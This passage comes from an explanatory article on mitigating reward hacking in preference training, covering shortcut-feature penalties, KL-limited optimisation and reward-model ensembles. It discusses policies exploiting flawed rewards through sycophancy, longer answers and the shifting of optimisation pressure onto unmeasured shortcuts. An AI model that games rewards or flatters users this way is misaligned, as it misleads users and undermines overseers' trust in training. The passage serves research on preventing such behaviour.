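If quality falls, they suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength would show that the original was too strong. If the correction doesn't help at any strength, the penalised feature was probably carrying useful information, as length does when a question needs a long answer.

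These tests require more resources than scoring a fixed set, and they can rule out substitution only among the features they measure. Developers can run similar checks before a release, as OpenAI promised to do for sycophancy after its April 2025 update.

Correcting several features at once leaves fewer places for the pressure to go. The method of Ye and colleagues, PRISM, changes the reward model's training loss in two ways. It demands a larger lead for the chosen answer when the two answers are alike in their unwanted features, so that the lead has to come from something else. It also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared correlations between the reward and each unwanted feature:

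$$\sum_j \mathrm{Corr}(r, f_j)^2.$$

The features can include length, tone and sycophancy, scored by simple rules or by a language model. Ye and colleagues report that accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons improved and that policies depended less on these shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues report that the reward's correlations with three measured shortcuts fell almost to zero, but nobody checked whether the pressure had moved to other shortcuts.

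Choosing features requires particular care for agreement. If users are mostly right, even a reward that tracked correctness perfectly would correlate with agreement, and forcing that correlation to zero would make the reward less accurate. The sycophancy score therefore has to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement.

### Weaker optimisation

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and optimise it less, by stopping early or by keeping the policy close to the base policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Both methods limit the benefit of optimisation as well as the damage from a flawed reward. To keep agreement with the man at or below 60 per cent, β must stay below about 2.9. At that pressure, the student gets a correct proof less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent at β = 10.

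Choosing when to stop also requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's mistakes.

Staying close to the base policy also preserves its faults. Many models agree too readily before preference training starts, and a tight limit on how far training can move them prevents a good reward from correcting this. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), which found that when supervision is unreliable, a limit strong enough to prevent overoptimisation also prevents the large changes needed to correct errors learned earlier.

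### Several reward models

Combining several reward models makes it harder for a policy to exploit the mistakes of any one of them. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, each reward model makes independent errors with a variance of 1, and all of them share further errors with a variance of 0.5. If everything follows a bell curve, the share of an apparent gain that is real when averaging $K$ models is

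$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 1/K}.$$

The share is 40 per cent with one model and 59 per cent with five. It cannot exceed 67 per cent, because averaging doesn't reduce the errors the models have in common.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested combinations of reward models in *Helping or Herding?* According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, an AI judge rated answers picked by a combination in best-of-N sampling significantly better than answers picked by a single reward model. But habits that all the reward models rewarded, such as writing longer summaries, persisted.

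Combining reward models should therefore help most with unusual answers that each model scores by guesswork. One model might greatly overvalue the answer that calls the man a hero, while the others do not. But if five models learn accurately from the same raters, each gives ordinary polite agreement a lead of 0.138, and averaging their scores leaves that lead unchanged.
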